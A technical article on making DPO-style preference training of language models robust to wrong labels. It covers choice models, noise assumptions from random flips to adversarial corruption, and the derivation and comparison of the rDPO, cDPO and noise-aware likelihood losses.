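# Noise-robust preference optimisation beyond DPO: corrected losses, choice models and finite-sample guarantees

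## How preference training works and what wrong labels do to it

Preference training comes late in the development of a language model, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good answers. It adjusts the model towards the answers that people like better. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a person (or another model acting as judge) preferred. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. They go directly into a training loss, including those with wrong labels.

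*RE-PO* (2025) describes a wrong label on a prompt that asked for a topic code, a single integer from 1 to 14, and forbade any further text. The answer labelled "preferred" starts with the right number, 13, but then adds a long series of unrequested problems and solutions, some of them plainly false. Training on that pair pushes the model towards ignoring its instructions.

Estimates of how often labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates of 1.44% for the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.09% for UltraFeedback, also public, and nearly 50% for the worst dataset. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the usual range at 20 to 40%. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled a human-verified set of pairs without language-model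 tools matched the verified labels only 76% to 81% of the time. The estimates differ partly because each group defines a wrong label differently, and settling on a definition requires a model of how people choose.

### From rewards to preferences

Suppose that every answer a to a prompt x has a true reward r(x, a), a number that nobody observes directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two such rewards into the probability that one answer wins:

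P(a beats b | x) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards are each preferred with probability 0.5, and an answer whose reward is 2.20 higher than the other's is preferred with probability 0.9. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards.

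A choice model is a formula that turns rewards into the probability of a preference or ranking. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) write the general pairwise case as P(a beats b | x) = g(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). The link function g never decreases and satisfies g(z) = 1 − g(−z), so the two answers' probabilities sum to one. Taking g to be the logistic function σ gives the Bradley-Terry model, and taking it to be the normal distribution function gives the probit model. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several answers.

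Under a choice model, a label can go against the better answer without any mistake. If a beats b with probability 0.9, one careful judgement in ten favours b, and two careful judges working separately disagree on 18% of such pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A flip is a separate error in which the dataset records the opposite of the judgement. The flip rate ε is the probability of this error, so the "true" label is itself a draw from the choice model. The percentages above are therefore not estimates of ε. Gao and colleagues, for example, count every label that contradicts the ordering by true reward, including labels from careful judgements of close pairs.

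### Two ways to train on the pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes two steps. Developers first fit a reward model r̂ to the pairs by minimising −log σ(r̂(x, winner) − r̂(x, loser)), averaged over the data. This is ordinary binary classification with the reward difference as the score. Then a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model itself, which this literature calls a policy π because it maps each prompt to a probability distribution over answers. The algorithm maximises

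E[r̂(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policy π_ref is usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Without the penalty, the policy can drift to answers unlike any in the data, where the reward model is unreliable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward r:

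π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which are far too many to evaluate. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, a) = β log[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] + β log Z(x). The term β log Z(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only differences between rewards. This leaves a preference probability in terms of the policy alone.

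The implicit reward of answer a is log[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)], which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The margin z is β times the difference between the implicit reward of the first answer and that of the second. The policy's predicted probability that the first answer wins is σ(z). When the preferred answer is listed first, the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(z). Rafailov and colleagues include β in the implicit reward and Chowdhury and colleagues leave it out, but the margin is the same either way.

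A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a weight proportional to σ(−z). The weight is close to one when the policy ranks the pair opposite to its label, and close to zero when the policy agrees with the label by a wide margin. This weighting is sensible when the labels are correct, because it focuses training on the policy's errors. But when some labels are flipped, mislabelled pairs that the policy already ranks correctly get the largest weights.

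### Policy classes, the gap and coverage

Proofs about DPO require specifying which policies training can reach. Chowdhury and colleagues consider policies of the form π_θ(a | x) ∝ exp f_θ(x, a), with parameters θ. The policy is neural if f_θ is a neural network, as in real language models, and log-linear if f_θ(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩ for a fixed vector of features φ. A log-linear policy is like a language model with every layer frozen except the last, where the frozen layers compute φ and θ holds the last layer's weights. For log-linear policies, the margin is β⟨θ − θ_ref, φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)⟩, which is linear in θ, so DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) bases its whole analysis on this reduction.

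A finite-sample guarantee bounds an error with a stated probability for a given number n of preference pairs. Ideally, that error is the sub-optimality gap, the expected true reward of a comparison policy minus that of the learned policy. The gap measures the quality of the answers the policy gives, which the training loss does not. Chowdhury and colleagues compare with the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, while Zhou and colleagues allow any comparison policy.

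No such bound is possible without an assumption about coverage, meaning how well the answers in the data represent the answers a policy might give. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, a (vague), b (wrong) and c (short and correct). If the reference policy gives a and b with probability 0.4995 each and c with probability 0.001, about two of every thousand pairs sampled from it will contain the best answer. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage of a policy π by the average of π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) over the answers that π gives, with higher values meaning worse coverage. This average is about 2 for a policy that always answers a and 1,000 for one that always answers c. Single-policy coverage is the value for the one policy chosen for comparison, while all-policy coverage is the largest value for any policy in the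 class, here 1,000. A guarantee that depends on all-policy coverage needs far more data.

Suppose the two pairs with c are missing, and let β = 1. One policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and almost 0. Another gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. Both have a margin of log 9 between a and b, so they have the same DPO loss on every pair in the data. The second policy would be much better if c were the good answer and much worse if c were dangerous nonsense, but the loss would be the same in either case.

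Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Importance of Online Data*. When the reference policy gives some answers zero probability, a policy can match the true rewards of all the others almost perfectly and still score minus infinity on the KL-regularised objective. RLHF needs only weaker coverage if its reward model is bounded, because it samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples.

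When answers share features, DPO can learn about some answers that are missing from the data. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 100 answers and 16 features, the preference pairs included only 50 of the answers, but DPO still raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among them. When they removed the features, so that one answer carried no information about another, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen answers regardless of their quality. This is why Chowdhury and colleagues' coverage condition requires answers from the starting policy to vary in every direction of the feature space. Correcting the labels does not help in directions where the answers don't vary.

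### What random flips do to a plain DPO fit

Now let random flips corrupt the labels: each label reverses independently, with the same probability ε below one half, whatever the prompt and the answers. Real errors are less regular than that (annotators slip more often on close pairs, for instance), but the simple assumption allows an exact calculation. A recorded win for a arises in two ways. Either a won and the label survived, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or b won and the label flipped, which has probability ε(1 − p). The sum is

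p̃ = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

With a true win probability of p = 0.9 and a label-flip rate of ε = 0.1, the observed win probability is 0.82. Plain DPO has no ε in its loss, so it fits the policy to 0.82. This gives a margin of log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52 instead of the true margin of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

Out of 100 labels on such a pair, 82 favour a and 18 favour b. At the correct margin of 2.20, each label for a pushes the margin up with a gradient weight of 0.1, for a total of 8.2. Each label for b pushes it down with a weight of 0.9, for a total of 16.2. Training therefore lowers the margin until the two totals are equal, at 1.52.

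| True win probability p | True margin | Fitted margin, ε = 0.1 | Fitted margin, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.40 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.20 | 0.41 |

Stronger preferences shrink proportionally more. At a flip rate ε of 0.1, a weak preference keeps about 80% of its margin, while a very strong one keeps less than half because no fitted margin can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). A smaller β would increase all differences in implicit reward by the same factor, so it cannot correct the uneven shrinkage.

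More data cannot correct this error either. A larger n brings the observed share of wins closer to 0.82, which is the wrong target. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy answers a with probability 0.9 and the fitted policy does so with probability 0.82. The rewards differ by 2.20, so a sub-optimality gap of 0.08 × 2.20, or about 0.18, remains however many pairs one collects. The size of this gap depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, both policies answer a practically always and the gap almost disappears, even though the margin is just as wrong.

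The gap can disappear because wrong labels shrink the preference without reversing it. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so for every ε below one half, p̃ lies on the same side of one half as p but closer to it.

That holds for the probabilities, but not necessarily for a fitted policy. Flips break the Bradley-Terry structure once there are three answers to compare. If a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.9 each, Bradley-Terry puts a over c at 0.988. After flips at ε = 0.1, the observed values are 0.82, 0.82 and 0.89, which correspond to margins of 1.52, 1.52 and 2.09. A policy's margin for a over c must equal the sum of the other two, so it can't match all three values. With equally many pairs of each kind, DPO's best fit is a margin of about 1.28 per step, which still gives the right order in this example. A policy with few features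 has to make many such compromises at once, and it can then get the order wrong. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, cite earlier results showing that even mild random flips reduce a linear classifier to something like guessing, while a sufficiently flexible model with enough samples is safe.

Experiments with language models fit this picture reasonably well. Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and dialogue, treating a much larger reward model's preferences as correct and flipping a controlled share of the labels. Below 30% noise, each additional ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels carry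 no information. Raising β did not generally recover the lost performance and sometimes reduced it further.

Correcting for label noise may recover some of the damage from wrong labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compared plain DPO with a noise-corrected method on dialogue data with 40% of the labels flipped. With GPT-5 as judge, plain DPO won 62.0% of comparisons with the starting model, and the noise-corrected method won 71.0%. Three human annotators found a smaller difference on 100 test prompts, with win rates of 62.6% and 67.6%.

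Loss correction predates preference training and comes from work on classification with noisy labels. Angluin and Laird proposed the random-flip model in 1988. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that if the flip rates are known, any bounded two-class loss can be replaced with one whose average over the flips equals the original loss on the clean label. On one synthetic dataset, their methods kept accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted. Patrini and colleagues extended the correction to many classes with a matrix of flip probabilities. Their "backward" version multiplies the losses by the inverse of that matrix. Their "forward" version passes the model's predictions through the matrix before comparing them with the noisy labels. The forward version has the weaker guarantee but did better in their experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues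 then applied the two-class correction to DPO. It carries over easily because a preference pair is a two-class problem, in which the input is a prompt with two answers in some order and the label records whether the first answer won. If the order is random, the two classes are symmetric, so a single flip rate replaces the two in the 2013 paper.

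## Stating what is assumed about the noise

Errors in real labels are not always random flips. Annotators may err more often on some pairs than on others or favour whichever answer appears first, and someone may corrupt labels on purpose. A loss or bound derived for one kind of error can fail on another, so the noise assumption has to be stated first.

Let y be +1 if the first answer of a pair won and −1 if the second did, and let ỹ be the label in the dataset. The choice model gives the probability p that y = +1. A noise assumption describes how ỹ may differ from y.

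### Flips and the randomness of choice

Choice models produce many labels that favour the worse answer, even when no labels are flipped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, so they knew the "true" reward of every answer. They drew labels for 300,000 pairs from the Bradley-Terry model without adding flips, and 33.6% of the labels favoured the answer with the lower reward. Bradley-Terry would give the same share if every pair had a reward difference of 0.68.

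The theorem on noisy labels by Aouad and colleagues covers only this choice randomness, not added flips. It assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry and are independent given the rewards. Under these assumptions, in a simplified setting with Gaussian rewards, the most a policy can gain from M comparisons grows like √(log M), or like the square root of the permitted KL divergence if that is smaller. Noiseless labels give the same growth, with a different constant in the lower bound.

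Treating 33.6% as a flip rate would badly distort the corrected probabilities. Solving the earlier formula p̃ = (1 − 2ε)p + ε for the true win probability gives p = (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.336, an observed win share of 0.664 becomes 1, and an observed share of 0.9 becomes 1.72, which is not a valid probability. If labels never went against the rewards, they would reveal only the order of the answers. The share of votes that random choice gives to the worse answer shows how far apart the two rewards are, so a correction should remove the flips but keep those votes.

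The literature does not always separate ambiguous preferences from incorrect labels. Chowdhury and colleagues motivate their method with "incorrect and ambiguous" preferences, but their noise formula reverses labels that already come from the choice model, so it covers only the incorrect ones. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) let clean labels follow Bradley-Terry in one theorem, but in the next they assume that a clean label always has a Bradley-Terry probability above one half, which would make every vote for the worse answer an error. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) separate the two clearly by assuming that the annotator's intention follows Bradley-Terry in a first stage and that outside factors flip the label in a second.

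### From random flips to an adversary

The table lists the common assumptions, starting with the noise that can do the least harm. A method that tolerates the noise in one row generally tolerates the noise in the rows above it, with some conditions on the noise rates.

| Assumption | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | P(flip) = ε on every pair, with ε < ½ | A faulty form swaps the two buttons on 10% of screens |
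| Randomised response | P(flip) = 1/(1 + exp(ε_priv)) on every pair | An app reverses 27% of votes before sending them, to protect the voters |
| Class-conditional flips | P(flip) = ε_p if y = +1 and ε_n if y = −1 | When the second answer wins, annotators still click the first 20% of the time |
| Pair-dependent flips | P(flip) = ε(x, a₁, a₂, y) | Annotators err on 5% of easy pairs and 35% of close ones |
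| Huber corruption | P(ỹ = +1) = (1 − α)p + αb, with any b from 0 to 1 for each pair | A random 10% of pairs go to a contractor who always picks the longer answer |
| Strong adversary | ỹ = y except on at most αn pairs, chosen after inspecting the data | An intruder rewrites 1,000 of 10,000 labels, all on one topic |

The random-flip model assumes that each label is flipped independently. An annotator who misreads the instructions and reverses a whole batch of labels violates this assumption, even if the overall error rate matches the flip rate ε. Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the learner knows ε, although in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

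With randomised response, someone really does know the rate. Warner proposed the method in 1965, and researchers on private alignment use it to hide individual votes. Software keeps each vote with probability exp(ε_priv)/(1 + exp(ε_priv)) and reverses it otherwise, so the flip rate is

ε = 1/(1 + exp(ε_priv)).

Either label is at most exp(ε_priv) times as likely under one true vote as under the other, which limits what an observer can infer about the voter. A privacy parameter of 0 gives a flip rate of 0.5, so the labels carry no information. A parameter of 1 gives a flip rate of 0.27, and 2.20 gives 0.10. For a flip rate ε, the parameter is ε_priv = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is also the largest margin that plain DPO can fit to flipped labels on a single pair. Zhou and colleagues point out that random flips and randomised response are the same model with different parameters, so an error bound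 for private labels also applies to random flips.

Class-conditional flips include random flips as the case ε_p = ε_n. When the two rates differ, the noise can do something that random flips below one half never can, which is to reverse a majority. The observed win probability of the first answer is

p̃ = (1 − ε_p)p + ε_n(1 − p).

Suppose the first answer truly wins 40% of the time. With ε_p = 0 and ε_n = 0.2, as in the table, it wins 52% of the recorded votes, and more data would only strengthen the wrong conclusion that it is the preferred answer.

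Pair-dependent flips, which Xu and colleagues call instance-dependent, include class-conditional flips if the rate can depend on y as well as on the pair. If the rate depends on the pair alone and stays below one half, the majority preference on every pair is preserved, but some preferences shrink much more than others. Repeated votes on a pair cannot identify its flip rate, because an observed win share of 0.6 could come from a true probability of 0.6 and no flips, or from a true probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.375. Estimating such rates therefore requires assumptions beyond the votes themselves, and Xu and colleagues model the rates using features relevant to annotation.

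*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Huber corruption, a noise model from a 1964 paper on robust statistics. Each label comes from the correct distribution with probability 1 − α and otherwise from an arbitrary distribution, which can differ from pair to pair. If the correct win probability for a pair is p, the observed one can therefore lie anywhere between (1 − α)p and (1 − α)p + α. Flip rates that depend on both the pair and the label, and never exceed α, allow the same range. The two assumptions are therefore equivalent for independent labels, and they differ mainly in how people use them. Researchers who assume pair-dependent flips usually try to estimate the flip rates, while those who assume Huber corruption want a method that works whatever the bad labels are.

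A drawback of the equivalence is that α must be at least as high as the error rate on the worst pair. If the error rate on close pairs is 35%, α must be 0.35, even if close pairs are rare and the average rate is 6%.

In their unified analysis, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define a strong adversary as someone who inspects the samples and then sets up to αn labels at will, anywhere in the dataset. Under Huber corruption with α = 0.1, about 90% of the labels on any large topic still come from the correct distribution. The intruder in the table can instead overwrite every label on a topic with 1,000 pairs and leave the other 9,000 pairs untouched, so that the overall share of bad labels looks the same. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad training examples, can take this form.

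The adversary can reproduce the weaker kinds of noise only if its budget is slightly larger than the expected number of corrupted labels. Huber corruption at α = 0.1 replaces an average of 1,000 labels out of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 30, so it exceeds a budget of 1,000 about half the time. A budget of 1,100 covers nearly every case. In *Square χPO*, Zhou and colleagues accordingly describe the Huber model as slightly weaker than strong corruption and random flips as weaker still.

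Two kinds of noise can also affect the same labels, and then their order matters. For example, a pair may have a win probability of p = 0.9, a privacy parameter of 1 and 5% of its labels corrupted to always favour the worse answer. If the corruption comes before the privacy flips, it lowers the win probability to 0.855, and correcting for the flips recovers that value. If the corruption comes afterwards, correcting for the flips also magnifies it and gives 0.826. Both papers by Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the two orders as separate settings.

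### Does shuffling the answers make the flips uniform?

In a preference pair, "first" and "second" are only positions. Swapping the answers turns a label of +1 into −1, which suggests that a difference between ε_p and ε_n cannot matter. Liang and colleagues assert as much in one sentence, without a proof. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, state it as a lemma: class-conditional flips are equivalent, in terms of the average loss, to random flips at the rate

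ε = π_p ε_p + (1 − π_p) ε_n,

where π_p is the share of pairs that the first answer truly wins. If the lemma held in general, a method for random flips would also handle annotators who lean towards one side.

The formal version, in their Appendix C.1, has two conditions. First, the score of a pair must change sign when the two answers are swapped, so that s(a₁, a₂) = −s(a₂, a₁). The DPO margin satisfies this, as does any difference between two rewards. Second, one must flip a fair coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two answers and reverse both the clean label and the recorded one.

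The proof first shows, correctly, that such swaps leave the average loss unchanged. A swap changes the sign of both the score and the label, so their product, which is all the loss uses, stays the same. The proof then correctly computes the flip rates after the coin tosses. Among the pairs that now have y = +1, a share π_p had that label originally and flip at the rate ε_p. The remaining 1 − π_p got it through a swap and flip at the rate ε_n. The pairs with y = −1 contain the same mixture, so the average flip rate is π_p ε_p + (1 − π_p) ε_n whichever position truly won.

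But random flips require the same rate on every pair, and the second step gives only an average over pairs. For example, suppose a dataset compares a strong model with a weaker one and always lists the strong model's answer first. Annotators who expect that answer to be better flip 40% of the labels on pairs that the weaker model won, and none of the others. Then ε_p = 0 and ε_n = 0.4, both below one half, as Nishimori and colleagues assume.

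Suppose half of the prompts ask for code, where the strong model truly wins 90% of the time, and half ask for poems, where it truly wins 40% of the time. It then wins 65% of all pairs, so the lemma gives a flip rate of 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14.

| Probability that the strong model wins | Code | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Recorded | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| What random flips at 0.14 would give | 0.79 | 0.43 |
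| Recorded value after correcting for 0.14 | 1.11 | 0.69 |

The actual flips push the probability for code prompts further from one half and reverse the majority preference on poems, whereas random flips would pull both probabilities towards one half. Correcting for random flips at a rate of 0.14 makes both errors larger and gives a probability for code outside the range 0 to 1.

Shuffling the order of the answers within each pair of the finished dataset changes none of this. The strong model's answer then comes first in half of the pairs, and a win for either position flips 14% of the time on average. But a win for the strong model still never flips, and a win for the weaker model still flips 40% of the time. Because the two models win different shares of code and poems, the flip rate remains 4% on code prompts and 24% on poems.

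This affects a result that Nishimori and colleagues build on the lemma. They use symmetric losses, for which l(z) + l(−z) is a constant K, and conclude that such a loss ranks any two reward functions in the same order on noisy labels as on clean ones. On a poem, where z is the margin of the strong model's answer, the average clean loss is 0.6K − 0.2·l(z) and the average noisy loss is 0.36K + 0.28·l(z). Changing l(z) moves the two losses in opposite directions, so training on the noisy labels favours the wrong answer. The conclusion does hold for random flips, the only kind injected in their experiments. Their simulation with unequal rates compares the loss before and after shuffling, which checks the first step of the proof but not the claimed equivalence.

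Their own motivating example is more extreme. An annotator always prefers GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, whatever the quality of the answers, so the label flips on every pair that GPT-3.5 truly won. If GPT-4 truly wins 80% of the pairs, the formula gives a flip rate of only 0.2, but every recorded label favours GPT-4, so no method can tell from the labels which pairs GPT-3.5 won. The flip rate of 1 on those pairs lies outside the lemma's stated range, but the example shows that a low average flip rate does not mean the noise can be corrected. Nishimori and colleagues list noise that depends on the pair as a limitation of their analysis, but they do not connect it to this case.

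Randomising the display order before labelling turns a bias towards a position into random label flips, provided the error depends only on where an answer appears. Suppose annotators make no errors when the first answer wins, but click the first answer 40% of the time when the second wins. Each answer appears first half the time, so a win for either answer flips at the rate (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2, whether the task is writing code or poems. Random order does not do this for a bias towards a particular model, a longer answer or a confident style, because that bias follows the answer to either position. Checking for a position bias afterwards requires a record of the display order, which is missing from a dataset that stores only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer.

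## Deriving the corrected DPO loss

When labels flip at random at a known rate ε, solving two linear equations gives Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, whose average over the flips equals the clean loss.

### Solving for the weights

Let z be the recorded winner's margin over the other answer, and let l(z) be the loss on the pair. For DPO, l(z) = −log σ(z). If the label were flipped, the loss would be l(−z). A natural candidate for the corrected loss is a weighted sum of the two, A·l(z) + B·l(−z).

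Now let z be the margin of the true winner. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and the pair contributes A·l(z) + B·l(−z). With probability ε it flips and the pair contributes A·l(−z) + B·l(z). The average is

[(1 − ε)A + εB] · l(z) + [εA + (1 − ε)B] · l(−z).

This equals the clean loss l(z) if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives A = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and B = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the corrected loss is

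l̂(z) = [(1 − ε) l(z) − ε l(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.1 the weights are 1.125 and −0.125, and at ε = 0.4 they are 3 and −2. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, as it should, since the labels then carry no information. Chowdhury and colleagues apply this formula to the DPO loss and call the result robust DPO, or rDPO. The proof that it is unbiased takes three lines:

E[l̂] = (1 − ε) l̂(z) + ε l̂(−z)

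= {[(1 − ε)² − ε²] l(z) + [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)] l(−z)} / (1 − 2ε)

= l(z), because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε.

The proof uses no property of l, so the correction is not specific to DPO. It is the two-class case of the "backward" correction by Patrini and colleagues. The flip matrix has 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε elsewhere, and the weights are the entries of its inverse.

Chowdhury and colleagues arrive at the formula differently, by looking for a preference score with the same log-odds as the noise-free model. They choose σ(z)^(1−ε) / σ(−z)^ε. The plain DPO probability σ(z) also meets this requirement, so the requirement alone does not determine their loss, and the unbiasedness proof is needed to justify the choice.

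Being right on average has a price in variance. For a given true label, the corrected loss is l̂(z) or l̂(−z), and the two differ by [l(z) − l(−z)]/(1 − 2ε). The variance is therefore

Var = ε(1 − ε) [l(z) − l(−z)]² / (1 − 2ε)².

Chowdhury and colleagues drop the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) from the loss and keep only the numerator. This leaves the minimiser unchanged, and they note that the variance then stays bounded for every ε if the policy's scores are bounded. But it also shrinks the average loss to (1 − 2ε) l(z), which approaches zero as ε approaches one half. With the factor kept, the corrected DPO loss at z = 2 has a standard deviation of 0.75 at ε = 0.1 and 4.9 at ε = 0.4, compared with a clean loss of 0.13. Averaging out the noise from flipped labels to the same precision would therefore take about 43 times as many pairs at ε = 0.4 as at ε = 0.1. The same factor appears in the error bound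 for the trained policy.

### Why the correction is a constant push

The logistic loss satisfies l(−z) = l(z) + z. Substituting this into the corrected loss gives

l̂(z) = l(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The whole correction is a straight line subtracted from the DPO loss. The gradient weight changes from σ(−z) to σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

A constant correction is enough because label flips weaken DPO's average push towards the true winner by the same amount, ε, at every margin. A clean label pushes towards the true winner with weight σ(−z). Flips reduce the average weight to (1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z) = σ(−z) − ε. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every label, right or wrong. The share of right labels exceeds the share of wrong ones by 1 − 2ε, so the net addition is ε. If ε is set wrongly, this addition is too large or too small.

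In the earlier example, with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, there were 82 labels for a and 18 for b, and plain DPO pulled the margin below its true value of 2.20. rDPO adds 0.125 to each weight. At a margin of 2.20, the upward pushes then total 82 × 0.225 = 18.45 and the downward pushes total 18 × 1.025 = 18.45, so the margin stays at its true value.

rDPO doesn't detect flipped labels. It gives each of them more weight than plain DPO does, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that its updates on flipped pairs are more aggressive in the wrong direction. They rely on the correct labels being in the majority.

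### Conservative DPO and the noise-aware likelihood

Two other losses also use ε. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It adds the second loss instead of subtracting it:

(1 − ε) l(z) + ε l(−z) = l(z) + εz.

This is label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε. The noise-aware likelihood leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. It takes the model's probability for the true label, works out the probability of the recorded label, and scores that:

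−log[(1 − ε)g(z) + εg(−z)].

Here are the gradient weights for one recorded label at ε = 0.1, with the logistic link for g.

| Margin z of the recorded winner | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Noise-aware likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 1.107 | 0.124 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.631 | 0.856 | 0.499 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 | 0.016 |

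cDPO and rDPO move the weight in opposite directions. cDPO subtracts ε, so its weight reaches zero at the margin log((1 − ε)/ε), here 2.20, and is negative beyond it. The loss on one observed pair is lowest at that finite margin, which protects against overconfidence. But it does not undo the flips. On the example pair, smoothing lowers plain DPO's target of 0.82 again, to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. The fitted margin drops from 1.52 to 1.13, even further from the true 2.20.

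The probability that a recorded label is wrong depends on which response it favours, but the cDPO formula looks like the expected clean loss for someone who believes this probability is ε for every label. Of the 100 true votes on the example pair, 90 favour a and 10 favour b. Flips turn nine of the votes for a into votes for b, and one vote for b into a vote for a. So only one of the 82 recorded votes for a is wrong, but nine of the 18 for b are. cDPO assumes an error probability of 10% for both groups.

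cDPO's advantage is lower variance. In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) analyse smoothing with a parameter α when the labels are uncorrupted draws from the choice model. The gradient is unbiased at α = 0 and has zero variance at α = 0.5, where it does not depend on the label. For a pair with p = 0.9, they find that α = 0.18 minimises the expected squared error of a single-label gradient. Their formulas also apply to rDPO. Smoothing by α adds αz to the loss, so rDPO is equivalent to smoothing with a negative α, equal to −ε/(1 − 2ε). The variance of the gradient scales with (1 − 2α)². At ε = 0.1, it is 0.64 times plain DPO's for cDPO and 1.56 times for rDPO. At ε = 0.4, the factors are 0.04 and 25.

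This makes one software setting easy to misuse. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, has offered both cDPO and rDPO through one argument, "label_smoothing". In an older version of the *TRL documentation*, setting this argument gives cDPO by default and rDPO only if the user also selects the "robust" loss. The current page, *DPO Trainer*, still uses the argument for the flip rate in the robust loss and accepts values from 0 up to, but not including, 0.5. A user who meant to undo the shrinkage but had the wrong loss selected would increase it.

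### Biased loss, correct parameter

Both alternatives are biased estimates of the clean DPO loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues reject them for that reason, but the bias matters much less for the noise-aware likelihood. The next table uses the example pair, with ε = 0.1 and a true margin of 2.20. The middle column shows the loss at that margin, averaged over the flips, when the true vote went to a. The clean loss in that case is 0.105.

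| Loss | Average over the flips | Margin fitted to many labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.325 | 1.52 |
| cDPO | 0.501 | 1.13 |
| rDPO | 0.105 | 2.20 |
| Noise-aware likelihood | 0.350 | 2.20 |

The likelihood gets the loss wrong and the margin right. A log-likelihood is lowest on average when the predicted probability matches the frequency of the labels, so its minimum satisfies

(1 − ε)g(z) + εg(−z) = p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

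For ε below one half, this holds only if g(z) = p. Chowdhury and colleagues also object that the log-odds of the predicted noisy label differ from the clean log-odds. They have to differ, because flips shrink the log-odds of the recorded labels and the model must reproduce that shrinkage to fit the data.

The argument requires the policy class to contain a policy that matches the true preference probabilities. Patrini and colleagues, who call the likelihood approach the "forward" correction, prove that it has the same minimiser as the clean loss if the network can represent the true probabilities. If no policy in the class matches them, a better fit on some pairs means a worse fit on others. With enough data, rDPO then gives the same trade-off as DPO on clean labels, because its average loss is the same function, while maximising the likelihood generally gives a different one.

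The likelihood gives improbable labels much less weight than rDPO does. At a margin of −4 its weight is 0.124, against 1.107 for rDPO, because a label that contradicts a confident prediction is probably a flip. This helps when the policy is right, but a policy that is confidently wrong learns slowly from the labels that would correct it. The likelihood loss is also nearly flat at both ends and therefore not convex in z, so optimisation can stall. The rDPO loss is the plain DPO loss minus a linear term in z, so it has the same curvature in z, and its training problem remains convex for log-linear policies.

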